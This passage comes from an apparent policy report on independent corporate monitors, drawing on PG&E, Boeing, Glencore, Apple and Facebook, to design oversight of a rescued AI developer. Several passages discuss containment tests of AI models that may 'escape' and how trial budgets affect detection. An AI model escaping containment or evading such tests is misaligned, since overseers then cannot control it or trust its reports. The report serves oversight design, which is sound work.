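PG&E gave a more positive account in its *Response to Request for a Final Report* (2021), writing that its discussions with the court had led to many concrete improvements. Filip agreed that the company had made progress in several areas but considered its wildfire prevention inadequate. Drought and decades of neglected tree work also made the fires harder to prevent. Alsup accepted that drought had made the fires worse, but said it had not started them and was a reason for PG&E to work harder.

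The probation ended anyway when it reached the statutory maximum of five years. The closest precedent appeared to rule out an extension, although part of its reasoning no longer held. Prosecutors did not ask for more time, and Alsup declined to act without a request. A rescue order should therefore specify when the government can extend it, for example if the monitor cannot certify compliance by the end.

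Less than a week later, on 31 January 2022, another state office, Energy Safety, awarded PG&E a safety certificate for meeting all the legal requirements, according to the University of San Diego's *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate* (2022). Energy Safety later found that PG&E had completed most of the tasks in its 2021 wildfire plan but had missed its objectives of reducing ignitions and the spread of fires. A company can thus qualify for a safety certificate, or complete most of its safety tasks, while the danger remains high.

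### The safety monitor that followed the bankruptcy

PG&E's bankruptcy restructuring plan needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the company's prices and safety. The commission approved the plan in May 2020 but required an independent safety monitor "functionally equivalent" to the federal one.

PG&E raised the money mainly from private investors and lenders, so this was not strictly a rescue, but the method would suit one. The company needed the commission's consent to recover financially, and the commission attached a safety condition that did not depend on any debt. The condition also avoided a weakness of safety terms in a Chapter 11 plan, because the regulator supervises the monitor instead of the bankruptcy court.

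The details appear in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution M-4855* (2021), in the draft that went to the commissioners in August 2021. PG&E and two groups that represent customers disagreed about almost all of them:

| Issue | What PG&E wanted | What the customer groups wanted | The draft's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Staff choose from three candidates that PG&E presents | Little or no role for PG&E | The commission's executive director chooses alone |
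| Length | Two years, later three | At least four or five years | Five years, with a possible extension |
| Access | No duty to hand over privileged documents | Access to privileged documents, with PG&E's objections noted | PG&E must try to supply comparable information |
| Payment | A chance to ask customers to pay later | Shareholders pay | Shareholders pay |

One group also wanted to rule out any contractor that had represented PG&E in the previous two years. The commission worried that this would leave too few qualified firms. It banned direct financial interests in PG&E and left its staff to review other conflicts case by case.

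The resolution handled privileged documents better than Volkswagen's decree did. If the monitor suspects that PG&E is abusing privilege, it writes to the commission. PG&E then has ten days to list the disputed documents and justify its claims, and senior officials decide how to resolve the dispute. PG&E must promptly give the monitor any material that is confidential but not privileged. However, PG&E's lawyers still initially decide what the monitor can see.

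PG&E signs the contract with the monitor, but the commission approves the text and is a "third-party beneficiary", which should let it enforce the contract itself. The monitor must be "embedded" in the company, with regular access to everyday decisions. It mainly checks whether PG&E is carrying out the safety work that reduces the most risk and whether the company keeps accurate records.

The commission chose Filsinger Energy Partners, an energy consultancy, as the monitor. Filsinger's second report found ageing equipment, a backlog of repairs and tree work, and nine changes in senior positions since November 2022, according to KTVU's *Aging infrastructure, missing data, and backlog of repairs hamper PG&E*. The third found a substantial fall in fires starting on days of high fire risk but mixed progress elsewhere, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Releases Third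 Report from Independent Safety Monitor*. These reports cannot show how much of the improvement came from monitoring, because PG&E had also changed its equipment settings to cut power faster.

Outsiders can use the monitor's reports, so its findings can have some effect even if it cannot impose penalties. Cal Advocates, the state office that represents utility customers, cited a May 2025 report when it asked the commission to make PG&E submit a plan for catching up on overdue line replacements.

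Filsinger also observes PG&E's operations for the state's emergency services office, under an arrangement the state extended in June 2025, according to Filsinger Energy Partners (2025). Filsinger Energy Partners' *North State District Attorneys’ Safety Monitor First Annual Compliance Report* (2023) describes its monitoring of PG&E for five county governments under an April 2022 court judgment. Holding all three roles gives the firm a deep knowledge of PG&E and saves the company from explaining the same things to three monitors. But a firm with several contracts connected to one company has more to lose if the relationship breaks down, and if it overlooks a problem in one role, it may overlook it in all of them.

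This arrangement would be hard to copy mainly because no federal agency has similar authority over AI developers. The commission could make demands because PG&E needed its approval, and it will still regulate the company after the monitor leaves. The monitor's term is also much shorter than twenty years and is due to end in early 2027 unless the commission extends it.

### Who can read a monitor's reports

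The four arrangements differ in how much the public can learn from them.

| Overseer | What the overseer judged | Who can read the reports | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's monitor | Design and implementation of the compliance programme | Justice Department and Volkswagen | Certification in September 2020 |
| Volkswagen's auditor | Specific duties in the civil decrees | The public, with redactions | No new violations in the final audit |
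| PG&E's federal monitor | Gas safety, ethics and later wildfire prevention | The court and the public | Probation expired; judge declared failure |
| PG&E's safety monitor | Risk reduction and safety records | Public summaries every six months; confidential briefings for the regulator | Due to run until early 2027 |

Root expected secrecy to make employees more frank, and the California commission argued that confidential briefings allow a "free and frank exchange of information". Secrecy also has a security advantage, because a public report on an AI developer could reveal weaknesses to attackers. But if every report is secret, outsiders have to trust the certification without knowing what the monitor found or how the company responded.

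The commission's mix of public summaries and private briefings seems best suited to AI. The summaries could give the number of tests, the failures, the missed deadlines and any access the developer refused, and the briefings could explain how a model had escaped. The government should define these categories in the order, or the developer might classify every embarrassing result as a security risk.

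At the end of PG&E's probation, Alsup published the monitor's report and asked PG&E and the monitor to identify anything misleading, inaccurate or incomplete in each other's accounts. Each could file up to 20 pages, plus exhibits. Readers could then compare the two accounts instead of relying on a summary the company had already negotiated.

### Whether monitored companies offend less

Volkswagen and PG&E are only two cases, and they suggest different conclusions. Better evidence would compare many companies with and without monitors, but there is surprisingly little of it.

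In December 2009 GAO reported that the Justice Department had no performance measures for judging how deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements contributed to its fight against corporate crime, and recommended that it develop some. Although the department could count its agreements, it could not show whether they had worked. The report covered the agreements in general, many of which had no monitor, so it does not show that monitors fail.

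In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the department before. This figure does not answer the question either, because it is a share of settlements rather than the proportion of companies that offend again, and it does not separate companies that had monitors from those that did not.

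A simple comparison of companies with and without monitors could easily mislead, because prosecutors tend to impose monitors on companies with serious offences or weak controls. Those companies may be more likely to offend again whatever the monitor does, so they could have a worse record even if monitoring helped. No one can know whether a monitor would have prevented the breach that prosecutors found at Boeing.

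Monitors also find violations that would otherwise stay hidden. If a monitored company reports five safety failures and a similar company without a monitor reports one, the second may have missed four others. Monitors can also appear more effective than they are, because companies often replace managers and spend heavily on compliance after a scandal and may have improved anyway.

PG&E's gas safety improved under the monitor while its wildfire prevention lagged, but comparing the two cannot show how much the monitor contributed. The gas reforms had started years earlier, the monitor took up wildfires late, and weather affects fires far more than pipelines.

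Serious corporate crimes are also too rare for a small study to show whether monitoring reduces them. If 10% of companies without monitors offended again within five years, and monitoring cut that to 5%, researchers would need roughly 430 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Far fewer than 430 companies have had monitors under Justice Department agreements.

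The Gujarat experiment avoided most of these problems by assigning the audit rules at random and measuring pollution directly. A government could not assign monitors to rescued AI developers at random, but it could have an outside team run the same containment tests before the monitor starts, every year during the order and for a few years afterwards. If other developers agreed to take the tests too, the government could compare their results with the rescued company's. The tests would show whether the models had become harder to contain, but with so few developers, they would not prove that the monitor caused an improvement.

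## What a monitor costs and who pays

Monitoring a large company can take dozens of people several years, and the company normally pays for it. A government planning a rescue needs a rough estimate of the cost, because a developer short of cash may argue that it cannot afford a thorough monitor. The figures that companies and officials have disclosed vary enormously, partly because they measure different things.

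### Fees at Zimmer, Apple and Glencore

*Corporate Crime* (Larence, 2009) reports the total costs of eight monitorships, based on a GAO survey of companies that had completed agreements with the Justice Department. The costs ranged from $200,000 to $38.7 million, with a median of $4.8 million. Monthly pay ranged from $8,000 to $2.1 million. Only 13 of the 23 companies replied, so these figures may not be typical.

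Zimmer's contract with John Ashcroft's firm was much larger than most of these, at $28 million to $52 million over 18 months, or about $1.6 million to $2.9 million a month. POGO's *DOJ Documents Shed Light on Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Corporate Monitors* gives $52 million as a maximum, so Zimmer may have paid less.

In October 2013 Judge Denise Cote appointed the lawyer Michael Bromwich to monitor Apple, after finding that the company had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices. Bromwich charged $1,100 an hour, and an antitrust specialist on his team charged $1,025. Bromwich's consulting firm added a 15% administrative fee to both rates, according to Fortune's *Apple seeks to freeze its antitrust monitor* (2013). The first two weeks cost $138,432.40. A full year at that pace would have cost about $3.6 million, though those weeks may not have been typical.

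Glencore, a mining and commodities trading company, had much higher costs. It pleaded guilty in 2022 over bribery and market manipulation and accepted two monitors. They started three-year terms in mid-2023, according to ABC News' *Commodities giant Glencore is ordered to pay over $150M*. The Justice Department ended both monitorships in March 2025, 15 months early, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Month in a Minute* (2025).

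The monitorships cost $57 million in 2023 and $85 million in 2024, according to Glencore's *Preliminary Results 2024*. Glencore's *Preliminary Results 2025* reports another $41 million, for a total of $183 million over about 21 months of work. The accounts do not separate payments to the monitors from any payments to Glencore's own lawyers and advisers.

| Monitorship | Disclosed figure | Period | What the figure covers |
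|---|---|---|---|
| Eight companies in GAO's survey | $200,000 to $38.7 million each | Whole monitorship | Total cost, as each company reported it |
| Zimmer | $28 million to $52 million | About 18 months | Expected value of the contract |
| Apple | $138,432 | First two weeks, 2013 | Monitor's first invoice |
| Glencore | $183 million | 2023 to 2025 | Two monitorships, possibly including related costs |

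Volkswagen's monitorship was probably expensive too, given the size of Thompson's team. But headcount is a poor guide to fees, because some team members may have worked on the monitorship only occasionally.

### Disputes over the bill

Eight days after Bromwich's appointment, an Apple manager tried to negotiate, offering him $800 an hour and his colleague $700. The manager also told him that Apple's expense policy allowed $15 for breakfast, $25 for lunch and $30 for dinner, according to Fortune's *Never get between an Apple antitrust monitor and his per diem* (2013). Bromwich replied that he was a court-appointed monitor and not one of Apple's lawyers, so Apple could not set his fees.

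Apple later asked Judge Cote to remove the monitor, partly because it said he overcharged. It complained that he had run up the first invoice before the two sides had exchanged any documents or scheduled any interviews. Cote instead criticised Apple's treatment of him and defended his hourly rate, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge rebukes Apple for its conduct to court-appointed monitor*.

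Companies without a judge to turn to were often more cautious. One told a US attorney that its monitor's fees were unreasonably high and the billing unclear. The US attorney told the company to settle the matter quickly with the monitor. The company signed the contract despite its concerns because it did not want to start on bad terms, according to Larence. Three other companies said they would hesitate to take complaints about a monitor to the Justice Department for fear of repercussions.

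Nine of the 13 surveyed companies thought the monitor's total cost was reasonable for the work done, and three did not. Some companies complained about how much work the monitor did. One had 20 to 30 lawyers billing it each day, and the monitor's team attended a meeting of a community service organisation, although the case was about securities fraud. Another, a small company, said its monitor filed none of the required reports for two years and then had to catch up, which made the final phase unexpectedly expensive.

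The companies also had little power to replace a poor monitor. Seven of the 13 had contracts with no dismissal clause, and three had contracts that prohibited dismissal. Only one company said it could end the contract, and it needed the Justice Department's agreement. These limits help keep monitors independent, but they leave the government responsible for dealing with a monitor who overcharges or does too little. The Justice Department was badly placed to do so because it was not a party to the contracts. A rescue order should therefore make the government a party to the monitor's contract and settle the rates before the monitor starts.

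### The company's own compliance spending

A company under an order also spends money on improving its own controls, which is easy to confuse with the monitor's fees. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company, 4:21-cr-00005-O Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) separates the two. It requires Boeing to invest at least $455 million in its compliance, quality and safety programmes between July 2024 and the end of the agreement. Money Boeing spends on carrying out the compliance consultant's recommendations counts towards that total, but the consultant's fees do not.

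Glencore had 261 people working on compliance, 35 of whom also had other jobs, according to Radical Compliance's *Diving Into Glencore Compliance Report* (2025). They were the company's own staff, not part of the monitors' teams. Meta's spending on its privacy programme is likewise separate from its assessor's fees.

An AI developer could blur the distinction between the monitor's fees and its own safety spending by announcing a large "safety budget" that includes research it would have done anyway. The order should require the developer to report the two amounts separately and show what its safety spending includes.

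Carrying out a monitor's recommendations can cost a company more than the monitor's fees. Danforth Newcomb, a lawyer who monitored York International in a foreign bribery case, told Corporate Crime Reporter that fees were "only the tip of the iceberg".

### The Justice Department's 2025 cost rules

In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division introduced stricter controls on what its monitors can charge. Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, set out the procedure:

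1. The settlement caps the monitor's hourly rates.
2. The monitor submits a budget for the whole monitorship with the first work plan, including the expected number of staff and hours.
3. Before each phase of the review, the monitor submits an updated estimate, and the Criminal Division must approve it.
4. The monitor cannot receive more than the approved amount unless the Criminal Division agrees in writing that the extra work is necessary.

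The total must also be proportionate to the seriousness of the crime, the company's profits, and its present size and risk.

The main argument for these rules is that nobody was controlling costs before. Commenting on the memo, Morgan Lewis wrote that companies had been wary of complaining and the government had been reluctant to interfere, which gave monitors what some called a "blank check". GAO's interviews support this. The rules could also make monitors more independent, because prosecutors approve the budget and the company has less opportunity to punish a critical monitor by disputing invoices.

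But a tight budget can limit what a monitor finds. If the assessor in the containment example could afford only 150 trials instead of 300, the chance of catching a model that escapes 1% of the time would fall from about 95% to 78%. With 100 trials it would be about 63%, and if the assessor missed the problem, the company would see only that the model had passed.

Investigating an unexpected problem is even harder to budget for. The monitor can ask for more money but has to show that the extra work is necessary, which may be impossible before doing some of it. The company also receives the budget and each new estimate, so it can see roughly how much effort the monitor plans to put into each phase. A government could reduce both problems by letting the monitor spend a reserve of perhaps 15% of the budget without prior approval and account for it afterwards.

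The proportionality test would need bigger changes for a rescue. A rescued developer may have committed no crime, so there would be no fine or loss to compare with the monitor's cost. Profit is also a poor guide to risk. Glencore had revenue of $231 billion in 2024 but made a loss of $2.7 billion, and a developer that needs a rescue will probably be losing money too. A rescue order should base the monitor's budget on what the developer's models can do and how many the monitor has to test.

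### An illustrative budget for an AI developer

Suppose a monitor needs 30 full-time staff, each working 1,800 hours a year at an average of $600 an hour. That costs $32.4 million a year. Keeping the full team for three years and a third of it for the next seventeen would cost about $281 million in total.

The $600 rate is an assumed average for a team that would include junior staff and engineers as well as senior lawyers, whereas most of the disclosed rates are for the people at the top. The highest-paid person at each monitoring firm in GAO's survey charged between $290 and $895 an hour, and Bromwich charged $1,100 four years later. The table shows how much the total depends on the rate and the other assumptions.

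| Scenario | First year | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, $600 an hour | $32.4 million | $281 million |
| $400 an hour | $21.6 million | $187 million |
| $1,000 an hour | $54 million | $468 million |
| $600 an hour, rising by 3% a year | $32.4 million | $357 million |
| $600 an hour, with all 30 staff for twenty years | $32.4 million | $648 million |
| Glencore's 2024 cost for three years, then a third of it | $85 million | $737 million |

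The Glencore scenario is probably too high for one developer, because Glencore had two monitors and operates mines and offices around the world. But it suggests that the main estimate is not unreasonably high.

A large developer could afford any of these sums. For one with revenue of $20 billion a year, the main estimate comes to about 0.16% of revenue in the first year and an average of 0.07% over the whole period. Even Glencore's $85 million was only about 0.04% of its revenue. A developer with revenue of $500 million would find it much harder, because the first year would cost about 6.5% of its revenue. It would need a smaller monitoring team, or one that concentrated on its most dangerous models.

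### Paying the monitor during a rescue

A rescued developer might pay the monitor out of its public loan. Taxpayers would get that money back if the developer repaid the loan, but not if the developer failed.

The government should still reserve the money at the start, because a struggling developer may fall behind on its bills. The first three years would cost $97.2 million, or about 0.5% of a $20 billion loan. The Treasury could hold back that amount from the first instalment and put it in the fund that pays the monitor. The developer would then have to top up the fund every year, even after repaying the loan.

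California's regulator could make PG&E's shareholders pay for the safety monitor because it controls the company's prices. No agency controls an AI developer's prices, so the developer could pass some of the cost on to its customers.

### Costs outside the estimate

The estimate covers only the monitor's staff, and computing time could add a lot. If one containment trial used $100 of computing time, running 300 trials every quarter would cost $120,000 a year for each model. Running 3,000 a quarter to catch rarer failures would cost $1.2 million a year for each model, or $24 million for 20 models, which is nearly as much as the staff would cost in the first year. The real cost per trial could be far lower or higher, depending on the model and the length of the trial.

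Some staff might also need security clearance, for example to see classified tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. If the whole team had to wait three months for clearance on full pay, the wait would cost $8.1 million. The government could avoid much of this cost by starting the checks before it chooses the monitor.

The developer would probably worry most about delayed releases. Suppose it expects a new model to bring in $5 billion a year, and the monitor's tests delay the release by two weeks. The developer would lose about $192 million in sales, roughly two-thirds of the main estimate of what twenty years of monitoring would cost. The loss could be smaller, since some customers might buy later. If the tests found a serious problem, the delay would serve the order's purpose.

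A developer that complains about the monitor's fees may therefore care more about the monitor's power to delay a release. The government could offer to shorten the delays by paying for more testers or letting them start before the model is finished. Cutting the monitor's budget could lengthen the delays, because a smaller team would take longer to run the same tests.

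## Acting on a breach: Facebook's penalty and Boeing's three agreements

A monitor or assessor can report a breach, but a government agency has to decide whether to punish the company. The FTC waited more than five years to investigate Facebook and then obtained a record penalty. About four months after an accident, the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken its agreement, but the company was neither convicted nor assigned a monitor.

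### How the 2012 order led to a $5 billion penalty

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first act of deception, so Facebook paid no penalty when it accepted the 2012 order. But once the order was in force, the government could ask a court for a civil penalty for each violation of it, up to a maximum that had reached $42,530 by 2019.

The law gives little guidance on how to count violations. If each of the 87 million people whose data may have reached Cambridge Analytica counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be about $3.7 trillion, far more than Facebook was worth. The maximum would be about $109 million if the whole affair were one continuing failure, penalized daily over seven years. Judges also consider the company's good faith, the harm to the public, what the company gained and what it can afford. In practice, the two sides bargained over the amount.

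The FTC had shown that it could act faster. In August 2012, the month Facebook's order became final, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million for breaching its own privacy order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. The FTC opened its investigation of Facebook only in March 2018, after newspapers revealed the scale of the Cambridge Analytica transfer. It could have started more than two years earlier, when the Guardian reported on Kogan's data collection in December 2015.

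PwC's favourable assessments made such a delay more likely. The FTC also had only about 40 people working on privacy and data security for the entire economy.

The government's July 2019 complaint went well beyond Cambridge Analytica. It alleged that Facebook had misled users about how much data their friends' apps could collect and about its use of facial recognition. It also alleged that Facebook had collected phone numbers for account security and then used them for advertising. When app developers broke its rules, Facebook allegedly considered how much money they brought in before deciding how to respond.

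The $5 billion penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue of nearly $56 billion, and about 23% of that year's profit. It was more than 200 times what Google had paid. But the alleged violations went back to 2012, and the penalty was about 3% of Facebook's revenue from 2013 to 2018, which came to about $162 billion.

In April 2019 Facebook set aside $3 billion for the penalty and warned that the total could reach $5 billion. Investors did not seem alarmed, as its share price rose the next day. But the company had also reported strong sales, so the rise does not prove that investors thought the penalty was small.

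### The dissents and Judge Kelly's approval

The FTC's commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. The dissenters, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, both thought $5 billion might be too little to deter a company of Facebook's size. They had several other objections:

- The settlement did not restrict how much data Facebook could collect or use for targeted advertising, so the company still had the same reason to break the rules.
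- It did not hold Zuckerberg personally responsible for past violations.
- It released Facebook and its executives from any claim that they had violated the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, including over violations the FTC had not yet discovered.

Slaughter wanted to take Facebook and Zuckerberg to court. The majority thought a trial could last years and would probably produce less than the settlement. Neither side could prove it was right, because nobody knew what a judge would have awarded.

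The release is the most worrying term for a future order. A government that does not know the full extent of a breach has no good way to set a fitting penalty for it, and the company may know much more about it. A rescue order could limit any release to breaches that the company has disclosed in writing.

Timothy Kelly, a federal judge in Washington, still had to approve the settlement. EPIC and other groups objected, but in April 2020, nine months after the government filed the case, Kelly approved it without changes. He asked whether the settlement was fair, adequate, reasonable and consistent with the law, not whether the government could have obtained a better one. He also gave considerable weight to the government's right to decide how to enforce the law.

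Kelly called the way Facebook had allegedly broken the law and the order "stunning". He thought the allegations raised doubts about whether the privacy laws were adequate, but considered this mainly a matter for Congress. So if the government settles for too small a penalty, a judge will probably approve it.

### Boeing's 2021 agreement and the door plug

Boeing's case began with software called MCAS, which could push down the nose of a 737 MAX without the pilot's command. Prosecutors accused the company of deceiving the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, about changes to the software. As a result, the FAA decided what training pilots needed without knowing how MCAS worked. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

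Under the deferred prosecution agreement of January 2021, Boeing paid just over $2.5 billion, but only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Another $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, and $500 million was for the victims' families. Boeing also had to improve its programme for preventing and detecting fraud. According to PubK Group, the Justice Department did not require a monitor because it attributed the deception to specific individuals and concluded that misconduct was not pervasive.

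On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term was due to end, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) explains that prosecutors were to drop the charge six months after the term ended, and could use those months to decide whether Boeing had breached the agreement during the term. Without those six months, they would have had two days to investigate. A rescue order should include a similar period, because a company's worst failures may come to light just as its obligations end.

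The department declared a breach on 14 May 2024. The agreement was about fraud, not aircraft safety, so the department based its finding on the certificates Boeing gives the FAA rather than on the door plug. Each certificate states that an aircraft is airworthy, and Boeing provides it before delivering the aircraft to an American customer. The employee who signs relies on the factory's records, so poor records can lead to a false certificate.

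The department's best evidence concerned "out-of-sequence" work, in which staff correct a missed or faulty step later in assembly, sometimes by removing and reinstalling parts. In its own assessments between 2021 and 2023, Boeing recognized that such work could lead it to deliver an unsafe aircraft. But senior executives prioritized moving aircraft through the factory over reducing this work, and the compliance staff responsible for preventing fraud took no part in the assessments.

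Boeing disputed the finding and told AFP, "We believe that we have honored the terms of that agreement," according to TRT World's *Boeing faces deadline to rebut US prosecution*. No court ruled on whether it had. The department itself credited Boeing with improvements, including more independent compliance staff and new training on being open with regulators.

As at AIG, the terms addressed the previous offence and not the main danger. An AI developer's order should make a safety failure itself a breach.

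### The plea deal that Judge O'Connor rejected

In mid-2024 prosecutors offered Boeing a choice between pleading guilty and going to trial. The company agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, invest at least $455 million in compliance and safety, and accept an independent monitor for three years. The deal gave Boeing no immunity over the door plug, according to TRT World's *Boeing agrees to plead guilty to criminal fraud charge over 737 Max*.

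The Justice Department would choose the monitor after hearing Boeing's views, and the monitor would report to the department. Some of the victims' families wanted the court to choose the monitor and receive the reports, according to FreightWaves' *Boeing’s $243M plea deal rejected by federal judge*.

Judge Reed O'Connor agreed that the court's role was too small. When he rejected the deal in December 2024, he wrote that the government's "attempt to ensure compliance has failed" and that the public interest now required the court to step in, according to ABC News. The department had relied on Boeing's own reports for three years, and he did not want it to oversee the company alone again.

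His other main objection was to a clause requiring the department to follow its diversity and inclusion policy when choosing the monitor. He wanted the public to be confident that the choice was "based solely on competency" (OPB, *Court rejects Boeing plea deal stemming from 737 Max crashes*, 2024). He devoted far more of his ruling to this clause than to the court's role, and law professors thought he had gone further than necessary (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Didn’t Need to Cite DEI to Reject Boeing Deal, Experts Say*, 2024).

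The rejection did not produce a stronger deal. O'Connor could only accept or refuse the agreement, not write his own, and the two sides were free to negotiate one that depended less on his approval.

### The 2025 non-prosecution agreement

On 29 May 2025 Boeing and the department signed a non-prosecution agreement. The table compares it with the two earlier deals.

| Term | 2021 deferred prosecution agreement | 2024 plea agreement (rejected) | 2025 non-prosecution agreement |
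|---|---|---|---|
| New criminal penalty | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Money for victims' families | $500 million | For the court to decide | Another $444.5 million |
| Required compliance and safety spending | No set sum | At least $455 million | At least $455 million |
| Outside overseer | None | Monitor for three years | Compliance consultant |
| Length | Three years | Three years' probation | Two years |
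| Who decides whether Boeing has breached it | Justice Department | Court, for breaches of probation | Justice Department |
| Criminal charge | Deferred | Conviction | Dismissed |

The department valued the deal at more than $1.1 billion. Only about a fifth of this was a new penalty, and $455 million was for Boeing to spend on its own programmes.

Boeing admitted the original conspiracy and must report any evidence that its staff have defrauded a regulator or an airline customer. If prosecutors decide it has breached the agreement, they must give it 30 days to respond and can then bring the charge again. They can also extend the agreement by up to a year, or end it early.

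The agreement also limited what O'Connor could do. Prosecutors needed his permission to drop the charge, but they had already promised not to pursue it even if he refused. A refusal would have left the case open with nobody willing to prosecute it, unless he could appoint a special prosecutor, as some families asked him to do.

The two years run from the signing or from the date Boeing retains the consultant, whichever is later. The department's case page does not name the consultant or give a hiring date, so it does not show when the agreement will end. The agreement will last until at least late May 2027 unless prosecutors end it sooner.

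The department addressed its letter setting out the agreement to Boeing's lawyers, including Mark Filip, who had been PG&E's monitor until 2022. His two roles show how easily lawyers move between monitoring large companies and defending them, though there is nothing improper about this.

### The case for the 2025 deal, and the case against it

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Consent Motion to Continue the Motions in Limine* (2025) gave several reasons for the deal:

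- It guaranteed payments and improvements immediately, whereas a jury might have acquitted Boeing.
- Boeing had improved its compliance programme since the 2024 plea deal.
- The FAA had placed full-time inspectors at each major Boeing factory, where they could audit the work and speak freely to staff. The department's new policy on monitors told prosecutors to take such oversight into account.
- The relatives of more than 110 crash victims supported the deal, supported settling before trial or did not object.

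One relative told prosecutors that the grief came back every time the case was discussed in court. A lawyer representing the families of 49 victims said that 47 of those families reluctantly approved the deal because it gave them finality, certainty and some compensation. But the 110 victims were about a third of the 346 who died, and other families wanted a trial.

Those families objected that the deal let Boeing avoid a conviction and did not serve the public interest. O'Connor agreed with much of this. According to The Texas Lawbook, he called the department's warning about the risk of a trial "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed an admission covering every element of the charge. He may have underestimated the risk a little. In 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, the only Boeing employee prosecutors charged over MCAS, although he had signed no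 such admission.

O'Connor also found it odd that the government had once thought Boeing's culture bad enough to need a monitor, but now expected the company to fix it by "retaining a consultant of its own choosing" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). The FAA's inspectors partly answer this objection because they have more power than a consultant. But they had long supervised Boeing, and the company had deceived their agency about MCAS.

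Despite these criticisms, O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He could not refuse just because he disagreed with the government about the public interest, according to Fortune (2025). The department had not acted in bad faith and had given real reasons for its decision.

### Why the families' appeal failed

The families then asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, to intervene under the Crime Victims' Rights Act. The Act gives victims the right to confer with prosecutors and be treated fairly. Three judges unanimously refused on 31 March 2026 in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*.

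The families' first complaint was about the 2021 agreement, which prosecutors had negotiated without telling them. O'Connor had already found that this broke the law. But the appeals court treated the agreement as a contract and held that Boeing's breach had released the government from it, so there was no longer anything to challenge.

Their second complaint was about the 2025 agreement. The court found that prosecutors had conferred with the families on a video call and had not misled them. It also held that the law gave it no power to review whether dismissing the charge was in the public interest.

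Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, called the ruling a "bait-and-switch" in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). The same court had told the families in December 2023 that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was premature, and it now ruled that the challenge was too late. Cassell is not neutral, but the sequence is hard to defend from the families' point of view. The government broke the law by not consulting them, and they never received a remedy.

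They asked the full court to rehear the case, which Boeing and the department opposed (Chiem, 2026, *Boeing, DOJ Say No Need For Full 5th Circ. Review Of NPA*). The court refused on 22 May, issued an amended opinion and closed the case on 18 June, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The department's case page listed no further appeal as of its 24 July update.

The same problem could arise with an AI developer. If only the government can enforce an order, people the developer harms may have no recourse when the government settles for too little. An order could give them, or a state attorney general, the right to ask a court to enforce particular safety terms. That right might also lead to weak or politically motivated claims, so it should probably cover only clear breaches, such as releasing a model without the required test.

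### How large a penalty has to be

A company that considers only money will compare what it gains from a breach with what it expects to pay. Economists usually trace this approach to a 1968 article by Gary Becker. The penalty deters the company only if:

> penalty × chance of punishment > gain from the breach

Suppose a developer can earn $2 billion by releasing a model without the required tests, and the government punishes such breaches 30% of the time. To deter the release, the penalty must exceed $2 billion divided by 0.3, or about $6.7 billion. With a $5 billion penalty, the developer would expect to pay $1.5 billion and would still be $500 million ahead.

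The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| $2 billion gain, 30% chance of punishment | $6.7 billion |
| The developer must also give up the $2 billion if punished | $4.7 billion |
| The penalty comes seven years later, and the developer discounts future costs by 8% a year | $11.4 billion |
| Close monitoring raises the chance of punishment to 80% | $2.5 billion |
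| Reluctance to enforce cuts the chance to 10% | $20 billion |

Delay matters because the company can use the money until it pays. Facebook paid about seven years after the first alleged violations, and by then its business was worth far more.

The table also gives a financial argument for monitoring. Raising the chance of punishment from 30% to 80% reduces the necessary penalty by more than $4 billion, while the illustrative budget for twenty years of monitoring was $281 million. But a monitor can raise that chance only if the government acts on the monitor's reports.

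By this measure, the official penalties for large companies look small. Boeing's two criminal penalties total $487.2 million. If the chance of punishment were 30%, they would deter only breaches worth less than about $146 million to the company. At the same odds, an FTC penalty of about $19.4 million for one continuing violation over a year would deter only breaches worth less than about $6 million a year.

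However, companies can lose far more than the penalty. By January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding of the 737 MAX would cost it more than $18 billion, many times what prosecutors later demanded. An AI developer might also lose customers after a serious accident, but they might have little reason to leave if its model mostly harmed other people.

The calculation also assumes that the company can pay and that its managers care about its long-term finances. A recently rescued developer may be unable to pay a $6.7 billion penalty and may have little left to lose. An executive may earn a bonus from an early release and leave before the company is penalized. The order could therefore require the company to withhold part of executives' pay for several years and to cancel the withheld pay after a serious breach.

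### When the government needs the offender

The chance that a breach is punished is the chance that the government discovers it multiplied by the chance that it punishes a breach it has discovered. If the government discovers half of all breaches and punishes 60% of those, the overall chance is 30%. Monitoring raises the chance of discovery, but the chance of punishment after discovery tends to fall when the government depends on the company.

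Bruno's *Boeing To Avoid Criminality In U.S. Deal For 737 MAX Crashes* described Boeing as the leading American aircraft maker and a large defence contractor. Its only comparable rival in large passenger jets, Airbus, is European. In March 2025, two months before the non-prosecution agreement, President Trump announced that Boeing would build the air force's next fighter, the F-47.

A conviction could have put Boeing's government contracts at risk. The 2024 plea deal left each agency to decide whether to stop buying from it. The 2025 deal involved no conviction, so that question did not arise. The Justice Department did not give Boeing's importance as a reason for the deal, and no document here proves that it influenced prosecutors. But agencies would have found it very hard to stop buying from Boeing, and its lawyers must have known this when they negotiated.

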